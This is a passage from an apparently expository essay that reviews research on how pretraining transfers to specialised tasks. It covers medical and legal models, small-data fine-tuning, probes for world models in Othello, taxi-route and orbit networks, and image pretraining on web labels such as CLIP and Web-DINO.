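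The effect of specialisation is easier to see in MedGemma, Google's open medical model, because its general counterpart, Gemma 3, is also public. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 models of the same size on general tests, and it surpassed much larger general models on medical images. In *PsychiatryBench*, it averaged 78.5 per cent on psychiatric tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2. It was among the best at classifying specific disorders, but on open-ended work such as drawing up a management plan it scored in the eighties, against about 96 for the leading general models. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the largest MedGemma often came second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper warns against concluding that medical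 tuning is useless, since the models also differed in age and size.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions from law firms to ChatGPT, three legal products and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind. ChatGPT was 80 per cent accurate, and the legal products scored between 78 and 81. The legal products cited better sources, scoring six points higher on average for source quality. The lawyers' overall score was 69, lower than any AI product's. Some of the companies tested are Vals AI customers, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so the remaining products may be a favourable sample.

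Specialisation helped much more in a narrower test. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Two commercial survey tools, from Westlaw and LexisNexis, got 58 and 64 per cent right. A general model with an ordinary document search got 66 per cent, and answering yes to everything would have scored 50. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped to build, reached 83 per cent. It keeps the hierarchy of the legal code intact, attaches definitions and cross-references to each provision, and then has a language model judge whether the provision is relevant. The team found that many of STARA's apparent mistakes were omissions in the government's own reference answers, and correcting for these raised its score to 92 per cent. They did not make the same correction for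 the commercial tools, so only the 83 is comparable.

STARA's advantage came from careful preparation of the documents around a language model. The commercial tools also specialise in law, yet they did worse than the plain search. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. A label such as "legal AI" or "clinical AI" is evidently a poor guide to how well a product will do.

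### How few examples adaptation can need

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model from Meta that had only been pretrained, using 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. In 43 per cent of comparisons, people judged its replies as good as GPT-4's or better. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what form an answer should take.

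Two projects in 2025 fine-tuned general language models on small sets of examples to improve their mathematical reasoning. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model and used them to fine-tune Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model then solved 17 of the 30 problems in an American mathematics competition, up from 8. Part of the gain came from making the model, during use, keep reasoning when it was about to stop. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues got a similar score with 817 examples.

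The objection to all three is that such a small set can only draw out abilities the model already has. *LIMO* contains good evidence for this. An older Alibaba model of the same size, fine-tuned on the same examples, solved only about a tenth of the competition problems, while the newer one solved more than half. The difference must come from earlier training, in which the newer model had seen far more mathematics. Both 2025 projects also started from a model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned at length, so the 1,000 examples are only the last and smallest part of the curated data behind the result.

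This is still a form of what Levine promises, since the last step took few resources, but it holds only for skills that the earlier training had covered.

### Where broad pretraining falls short

More pretraining can make fine-tuning harder. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small open model with a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same fine-tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. They attribute this to its weights becoming more sensitive to any change, so that fine-tuning disturbs more of what the model has learned. A billion weights is very few for so much text, and larger models may show this effect only after much more pretraining.

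General language models are also weak on rare facts, as Kalai and Vempala's statistical argument would predict. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. One model with 176 billion weights correctly answered about 25 per cent of the questions that had around ten relevant documents, and over 70 per cent of those that had around 10,000. Larger models did better, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions well. Letting the model look documents up helped much more.

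Legal citations are facts of this kind, and they show how unevenly a general model's abilities can develop. On Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top three models in October 2026 were all general ones, each scoring about 88 per cent. Yet *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. It also cites earlier tests in which general models gave false information on at least 58 per cent of legal queries. Access to legal databases reduced the problem, but commercial tools with that access still gave false information on 17 to 33 per cent.

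Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts it lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on question-and-answer pairs and varied the share that contained facts it did not already know. The model learned the new facts more slowly than examples that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had previously got right, and these mistakes increased roughly in proportion to the share of new facts. For a firm with its own body of facts, this favours giving the model documents to consult.

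Teaching a generally trained model new skills also takes a lot of work at the leading companies. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in its newsletter, The Batch (2025), that progress became harder once these companies had used up most of the open web. To make a model good at one programming language or one area of finance, researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng called this process piecemeal and noted that people generalise much further from far less text.

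That practice is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with no other fine-tuning first. The model's success rate on the mathematics competition used in *s1* rose from about 16 per cent to over 70, so most of its final score on this test came after pretraining.

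It is hard to say how far that holds for today's leading models, because their makers do not publish results for each stage. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it credited improvements "across the board, including in pretraining", but The Batch noted that it did not disclose its data or methods. A single percentage for each stage's contribution might mean little anyway, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right. A network with random weights would almost never solve a competition problem by chance, while DeepSeek's model could solve about one in six before reinforcement learning.

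## Orbits, board games and street maps: does good prediction bring a model of the world?

The language results show that broad pretraining can greatly reduce the task data needed, but they don't show what the model learned that makes this possible. Levine's explanation is that it learned general knowledge of the world. That is hard to check with web text, because nobody can write down everything that produced the text. Some researchers have therefore trained models on data from small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, the streets of Manhattan or planets that obey Newton's law of gravity.

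A *world model* is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes, which a model can use to answer questions beyond its training task. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets accurately from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws explained that geometry and answered questions it could not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

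Accurate prediction alone is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

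### Reading a board out of a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs trapped between two of their own. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5", without the rules or any picture of the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the figure rose only to 0.02 per cent, so the network was not just repeating memorised games.

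To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the team used a *probe*, a second, much smaller model. They trained it to predict whether each square was empty, black or white from the numbers the network computes internally while processing a game. When tested on other games, their best probe got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong.

Results like this are easy to overinterpret. The same kind of probe got about 74 per cent of squares right on an untrained network with random weights, whereas always answering "empty" gets 53 per cent. Even random processing preserves some information about the moves, from which the probe can compute part of the answer itself. The network may also contain information that it never uses. For example, a probe of the shop's email model might recover the hour at which each customer wrote, even if the hour has no effect on how the model sorts the message.

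To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the predictions change. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then let the network finish its calculation. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network uses its record of the board to choose moves.

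Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's record of the board is simpler than Li's team had thought. The network marks each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. With those labels, they could read 99.6 per cent of squares correctly using a probe that only takes weighted sums. But in the second half of a game, the network often found the legal moves before it had worked out the whole board. They suggest that it also has a simpler method for positions with few empty squares. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

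Web text does not determine the state of the world it describes in the way that Othello moves determine the board. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map in Meta's Llama-2 models, which had trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through each model and trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude. The probe explained 91 per cent of the variation in position for the largest model, with 70 billion weights, and 88 per cent for the smallest, with 7 billion. For places within New York City the figures were 36 and 22 per cent, so the larger model was much better on the more obscure places.

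The map could have come from the probe rather than the model. If the model recorded only which country each place was in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates during its own training and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training and tested it on places in that country. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe placed the missing country in roughly the right direction but not at the right spot, which they call weak evidence that the model has a geography of its own. They also found single neurons that track location or date, and took these as strong evidence that the model uses such features. They conjecture, but do not show, that these features belong to a fuller model of cause and effect.

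### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues argued that probes and checks for legal moves are too lenient as tests, and tried stricter ones on networks that give taxi directions. They generated routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, wrote each as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips, and a probe identified the taxi's current intersection about 91 per cent of the time.

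If two drives reach the same corner by different routes, with the same destination still ahead, the driver has the same options after both. A network with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations after either drive. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and a network with 1.5 billion weights, trained on random routes through the city, scored 0.50. The team also drew the map implied by the second network's directions, which contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

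They then replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69 per cent of the time when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour, down from 99 per cent without detours, and only 8 per cent of the time when the chance was 10 per cent. The network trained on wandering routes still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

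Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the 1.5-billion-weight network and found a much better map than one would expect from its directions. They could identify almost every intersection from the network's internal numbers. When they edited those numbers to move the taxi to a corner beside its destination, the network's next turn was correct for the new corner in 93 per cent of test scenes, compared with 8 per cent when they used a random corner's numbers and none without the edit. The network also has a kind of compass that points to the destination. Removing it left the network's turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

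They trace the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, which interfere with one another when the signal for the current position is weak. The signal weakens most when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which was the case in 0.1 per cent of the training data and 5.4 per cent of one of the tests. The network then sometimes proposes a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. On that test, strengthening the correct signal cut the share of rides with an illegal turn from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent. On the detour test, it raised success only from 63 to 72 per cent, so losing track of the position may not be the whole explanation.

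Both studies found that the routes in the training data matter a great deal. By Beckmann and colleagues' measure, the network trained on shortest routes could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections, compared with 99.6 per cent for the network trained on wandering routes. Shortest routes cover few of the ways a driver can arrive at an intersection. Network size mattered less. A much narrower network trained on wandering routes completed 78 per cent of detour rides, more than the 1.5-billion-weight network did.

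Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. Two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible should also allow the same further clues, but GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of this.

### Planets without gravity

The orbit experiment tests what a model can do with its knowledge after fine-tuning, so it bears most directly on transfer. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions in systems it had not trained on.

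In Newton's mechanics, the future of such a system depends on its *state*, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The team fine-tuned the network on 100 tiny datasets in turn, each with 100 examples whose answers were a simple function of the state. With so few examples, the network's answers on other cases show which cases it treats as alike. The team calls this an *inductive bias probe*. It tests how the network learns a new task, whereas an ordinary probe tests what someone can read from the network's internal numbers. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

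The team then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 systems, the team used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of one mass, with no distance in it at all. A simple method given the true state recovered the correct law all five times.

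The strange formulas add little to the finding that the predictions were poor, because the search has to fit a formula to whatever predictions it is given. A more serious objection is that the network could not have learned a planet's mass from the orbits, because that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star. The team allowed for this in the larger test by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so only the distance varied within a system. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better.

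The same study includes a small test of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general models from 2025. Each received a planet's path and 10 of its 450 force values, and had to predict the rest. Most of their predictions were poor, though their training text must have included Newton's law many times. But the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces, so the test shows only that they failed to recognise that the law applied.

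### One representation for every kind of data

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) are much more optimistic about large models. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Huh and colleagues reason that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should push models towards the same one.

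They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some models learn by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that did not. For two observations a and b, the best such model settles on a similarity of

K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

plus a constant. P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If thunder occurs in 1 per cent of moments, but in half of those near lightning, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities would be the same in pictures as in words, and both models would arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover them.

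To measure convergence, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, and for its caption the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They also noted that robotics did not yet show the same convergence, partly because robots are expensive and slow, which limits the amount and variety of training data.

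Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with far more pictures to choose from. One pair of models scored 0.135 with 1,024 pictures but 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs trained on the same kind of data still agreed about as well as before. A small collection often has no close match, so both models pick something in the same broad category. In a large one, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose and a language model a car of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

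Some of the apparent convergence may come from how it is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that some similarity scores are sensitive to network size. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that whole representations converge, but not the evidence about near neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that agreement between two models cannot show what their representations are about. For instance, if lynxes in the training data nearly always appear in snow, two models could agree perfectly because both respond to snow.

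Other results are more favourable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that separately trained vision and language models share distinctions that match human judgements. Koepke and colleagues found that, in the original test, the match between language and vision models stopped improving with recent language models. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it continues to improve if the captions are clean and informative, though models of different data types remain much less alike than models of the same type. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) suggests that scaling up models is an inefficient way to improve the match. It describes a text model with 109 million weights that matches vision models better than language models with 70 billion weights do. The smaller model was trained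 with an objective other than next-word prediction.

If models trained on web data capture only the broad categories of the physical world, a robot can learn from them what a car door is, but perhaps not the exact angle of the handle in front of it.

### Near tasks and distant ones

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argued in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that language models learn large collections of rules about symbols rather than a model of the world. He points out that people can play a game of Othello with pen and paper, but cannot sweep a floor that way. He also cites a rule that other researchers found in the Othello network, that the square B4 is empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves. This often holds in the training games, but not in every possible game. He argues that next-word training will favour any such rule that is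 easier to learn than a world model.

His point about floors is a good reason not to extend the Othello results to robots. His broader conjecture looks too strong given the work on taxi routes, where a network trained only to predict the next turn contained a usable map but gave unreliable directions. A model can contain both a partial representation of a world and shortcuts, and use whichever its training has strengthened for a given case.

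This partial knowledge can still be very useful. The inductive bias probe showed that Othello networks tend to treat different boards alike if they allow the same legal moves, but Vafa and colleagues found that pretraining on moves helped the networks answer new questions about the board. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, correctly judged whether black or white had more discs 96 per cent of the time with pretraining and 75 per cent when trained from scratch. Among the five types of network in the study, those whose answers in the probe depended more closely on the actual board also tended to gain more from pretraining. The experiment on planetary forces had no from-scratch baseline, so it shows that the network had not learned Newton's law, but not whether pretraining helped.

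A model that has learned a collection of regularities should therefore transfer well only to tasks that depend on them, and people may misjudge which tasks those are. A detour uses the same streets as any other trip, but a network trained only on perfect routes handled detours badly. Robots trained mostly on demonstrations of a task going right may have similar trouble when something goes wrong.

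For the shop, a model that finds complaints by their angry words would probably transfer well from product reviews to email but miss polite complaints. An average score on typical emails might hide this problem, so the developer should also test the model on emails where relying on angry words gives the wrong answer.

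## Photographs with hashtags and captions

Levine expects web pretraining to teach a robot model what the objects in view are and roughly where they are. Research on image models has tested both, since some tasks require only naming an object and others require locating it. Pretraining on web labels has helped much more with naming objects than with locating them.

### Labels that nobody checked

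In 2017, ImageNet was still the usual pretraining set for images, with 1.28 million hand-labelled photographs in a thousand categories. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, tried JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels using web signals, links between pages and user feedback, and about 20 per cent of them were wrong, including some that mixed up tortoises and tortoise-shell glasses.

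The team pretrained a network on these images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. It named 79.2 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent for the same network trained on ImageNet from scratch. The team also tested object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which a model must name each object and draw a box around it. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and drops when the model misses objects or misplaces boxes. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 34.3, and one pretrained on ImageNet and then JFT-300M scored 37.4. Because both were pretrained on ImageNet, the three-point difference measures only what the extra images added.

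To see how the gain depends on the number of images, the team also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of points. Larger networks gained more, with about 3 points for a network with 152 layers and 1.9 for one with 50. Overlap could have inflated the results, since 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs had a near-copy in JFT-300M, but removing those photographs from the test only changed the pretrained network's ImageNet score from 79.2 to 79.3.

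Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook pretrained models on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images, using the hashtags as labels (*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, 2018). People add hashtags to make pictures searchable, so many hashtags name something visible, such as #cat, but *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) notes that others, such as #repost, do not. The 2018 team merged synonyms like #brownbear and #ursusarctos and did little other cleaning.

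Their best network reached 85.4 per cent on ImageNet, against 79.8 for the same kind of network trained on ImageNet alone. With pretraining, accuracy rose from 84.2 to 85.4 per cent as the computation per image grew about fourfold, whereas without it larger networks stayed near 79.6 per cent. The gain again followed the logarithm of the number of images, although the line flattened between one billion and 3.5 billion.

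Mahajan and colleagues also deliberately replaced some of the hashtags with random ones. Replacing a tenth lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing a quarter lowered it by about two, roughly as expected if scattered errors cancel out.

The choice of hashtags mattered more. The network that scored 85.4 per cent was pretrained on 940 million images with 1,500 hashtags, which the team had picked to match ImageNet's categories. On ImageNet, networks trained with those hashtags beat networks trained on twice as many images with 17,000 hashtags. On a harder test with 9,000 categories, networks trained with the larger vocabulary scored about 7 points higher. Sun and colleagues had found almost no such effect on COCO, where pretraining on 30 million images scored 31.9 with all 18,291 categories and 31.2 with about 1,000. COCO has only 80 kinds of object, so a larger vocabulary probably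 helped little.

Pretraining on hashtags helped less with locating things in an image. On COCO, the best score rose from 43.7 with ImageNet pretraining to 45.2 with Instagram pretraining, and most of the gain seemed to come from naming objects better. When the task was to mark points on people's bodies, a network pretrained on hashtags scored 65.3, while one pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.0. A hashtag applies to the whole picture, so a network can learn to predict #dog without learning where the dog is.

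### Matching pictures to captions

A network trained on hashtags can predict only the hashtags on its list. OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learned from captions instead. The team searched the web for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 words or phrases. They kept up to 20,000 results for each and collected 400 million image-text pairs in total.

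"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" first describes a model trained to write each picture's caption word for word. The model learned slowly because many different texts could accompany the same picture. A simpler model that predicted only which words occur, in any order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as efficiently. Training a model only to match captions to pictures was another four times as efficient.

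Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, or vector, and a second network turns each caption into a vector with the same number of entries. The program scales every vector to length 1, then multiplies each image's vector by each caption's, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and lower as the angle between them grows. The batch gives a 32,768 by 32,768 table of similarities, in which only the diagonal entries belong to real pairs.

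For image *i*, the model's probability for the correct caption is

p = exp(s × I_i·T_i) / Σ_j exp(s × I_i·T_j)

where I_i is the image's list, T_j is the list for caption *j*, and s is a scale that the model learns along with its weights. The penalty is −log p. The program does the same for each caption over all the images, averages the two penalties and adjusts both networks to reduce the average.

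Suppose a batch contains only three pairs, and a photo of a lynx has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with one about a cat and 0.10 with one about a bridge. At the starting scale of about 14.3, the correct caption gets a probability of 0.65 and the penalty is 0.44. Training then raises the photo's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the others. At the maximum scale of 100, the same similarities give a probability of 0.99.

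The wrong answers don't have to be collected separately, because they are the other captions in the batch. Some of them will not really be wrong, as when two people post photos of a lynx. SigLIP, a later Google model, classifies each pair of photo and caption separately as a match or not, so its training depends less on the size of the batch. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) sets out the formula.

CLIP can do zero-shot classification because category names are text too. If the shop wanted to sort customers' photos of their deliveries, its developer could write "a photo of a torn parcel" and "a photo of an intact parcel", run both through the text network and assign each picture to the closer description. The wording affects accuracy, partly because a bare name such as "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. Using the template "A photo of a [name]." instead of the name alone raised ImageNet accuracy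 by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5.

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 76.2 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the best earlier zero-shot result of this kind. It matched ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 that had trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled examples a simple classifier built on CLIP's features would need to do as well as zero-shot CLIP. The median over their datasets was 5.4 examples per category, with a range from less than one to 184, and the figure for ImageNet was 16. Describing the categories therefore often replaced only a handful of labelled pictures. The features, which both methods used, reduced the need for labelled data much more. With plentiful labels, a classifier on those features usually beat zero-shot CLIP by 10 to 25 percentage points.

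### When the baseline catches up

Kaiming He and Ross Girshick, who had both worked on the Instagram project, published a more sceptical result about pretraining the same year. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared COCO detectors trained with and without ImageNet pretraining, using settings that suited the pretrained ones. After a typical training time, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After three times as long, the detector trained from scratch had caught up, with 41.3 against 41.1. Earlier comparisons had often stopped training too soon, so the early lead from pretraining appeared to be lasting.

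They then cut the number of labelled COCO images. The scores for the same detector design were:

| Labelled COCO images | With ImageNet pretraining | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

On COCO, pretraining made no difference to the final score until the task data fell below 10,000 images. Pretrained detectors still scored higher on PASCAL VOC, 82.7 to 77.6, even though it has 15,000 images, so the threshold doesn't depend on image count alone. PASCAL VOC has fewer objects in each image. On COCO, detectors trained from scratch also scored about one point higher when the test required tightly placed boxes. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a dataset like ImageNet, whose labels don't include position, helps little with placing boxes precisely.

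Pretraining on photographs of everyday things may also be poor preparation for other kinds of image. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for small red dots that indicate damage from diabetes. The score is the chance that a model ranks an eye that needs a specialist above one that does not. With roughly 250,000 training images, ResNet-50 scored 96.4 per cent from scratch and 96.7 with ImageNet pretraining. A network less than a twentieth of its size scored 95.8 either way. On chest X-rays, pretraining helped with some diseases and hurt slightly with others.

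With 5,000 eye images, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2 to 94.6. It raised a network about a third as large only from 93.6 to 93.9, so much of ResNet-50's gain came from offsetting the problem of being too big for the data. The team also tried random weights matched to the pretrained ones, as Erhan and colleagues had done with handwritten digits. At 10,000 images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3 with ordinary random weights, 94.4 with the matched ones and 94.8 with full pretraining. Nearly three-quarters of the gain therefore required no learned features, a far larger share than on the digits. The features that the network did reuse were mostly in its lowest layers, and edge detectors that the team generated from a formula worked as well as the pretrained first layer.

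Evidence on this point remains mixed. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) describes good results on colour medical images and doubts about grey-scale ones. More recent general models do better. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work in which DINOv3, pretrained on web photographs without labels, improved the outlining of structures in medical images. The 2019 result should therefore count against ImageNet pretraining in particular.

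### How often a thing appeared

CLIP's ImageNet score is called "zero-shot" because the model was given no labelled ImageNet examples, but its pretraining data could still include pictures of ImageNet categories such as goldfish. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from standard tests appeared in the pretraining data of CLIP-type models. They included a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture.

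Accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of how often it appeared in the pretraining data. If going from 100 pictures of a bird species to 1,000 raised accuracy on that species by 10 points, the next 10 points would take another 9,000 pictures, and the 10 after that another 90,000. The pattern held across the CLIP-type models and pretraining sets tested, and also appeared in image generators.

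Near-copies of the test pictures are more likely to appear in the pretraining data for frequent concepts, which could explain the link between frequency and accuracy. The team examined a model trained on a set of 200 million images with the 50 million most similar to the test pictures removed. Its accuracy fell considerably, but the link remained, as it did for models trained entirely on computer-generated images and captions. The link is still a correlation, and common things may be easier to recognise for other reasons, but these controls make it unlikely that near-copies alone explain it.

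Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in every collection, and the rare concepts were largely the same in each. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. For the shop, a general model should recognise a torn cardboard box without labelled examples, but it would probably need them to recognise an unusual fault in the shop's own product.

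### Labels or pictures

The gains so far could come from the labels or from the variety of web pictures. Comparing CLIP with the best image-only models could not settle this, because they had trained on different data. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore trained both kinds of model on the same two billion web images, CLIP with the captions and Web-DINO without them.

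Web-DINO uses DINOv2, a method from Meta. A "student" network and a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's, receive different crops of the same picture. The student learns to match the teacher's output and to fill in parts of the picture hidden from it.

To compare the image networks, the team froze each one, connected it to the same language model, trained the combination to answer questions about pictures and scored it on 16 benchmarks. CLIP's scores stopped improving at about three billion weights, whereas Web-DINO's kept rising up to seven billion, the largest size in the study. Web-DINO's average matched or beat CLIP's from five billion weights upwards. Image-only models trained on ImageNet's narrower range of pictures did worse and did not improve with size, so scale helped only when the pictures were varied.

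Captions kept their advantage longest on questions about charts, documents and printed words. Fan and colleagues suspected that web pictures already contain plenty of text to learn from. They selected pictures that showed text and retrained a two-billion-weight Web-DINO on those, repeating them so that every model saw two billion examples:

| Two-billion-weight model | Average score | Charts and printed text |
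|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, the 50.3% of images that contain text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, the 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

About 26 million well-chosen images thus helped more with reading charts than two billion captions did. The comparison favours Web-DINO, though, because CLIP was not trained on the filtered images. The "language-free" data also depended on language, since the collection follows CLIP's recipe, which selects images by their accompanying text. The language model that turned the features into answers had learned from text too.

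The comparison also depends on model size. Web-DINO with seven billion weights scored 55.2, close to SigLIP's 55.4 and the 56.3 of its successor, SigLIP 2, at the same image resolution. Those two models had seen more than five times as many examples but have only about 400 million weights. Captions seem to help a small network find useful features sooner. A model trained only on pictures also cannot sort images by category name, because it never learns to connect pictures to words.

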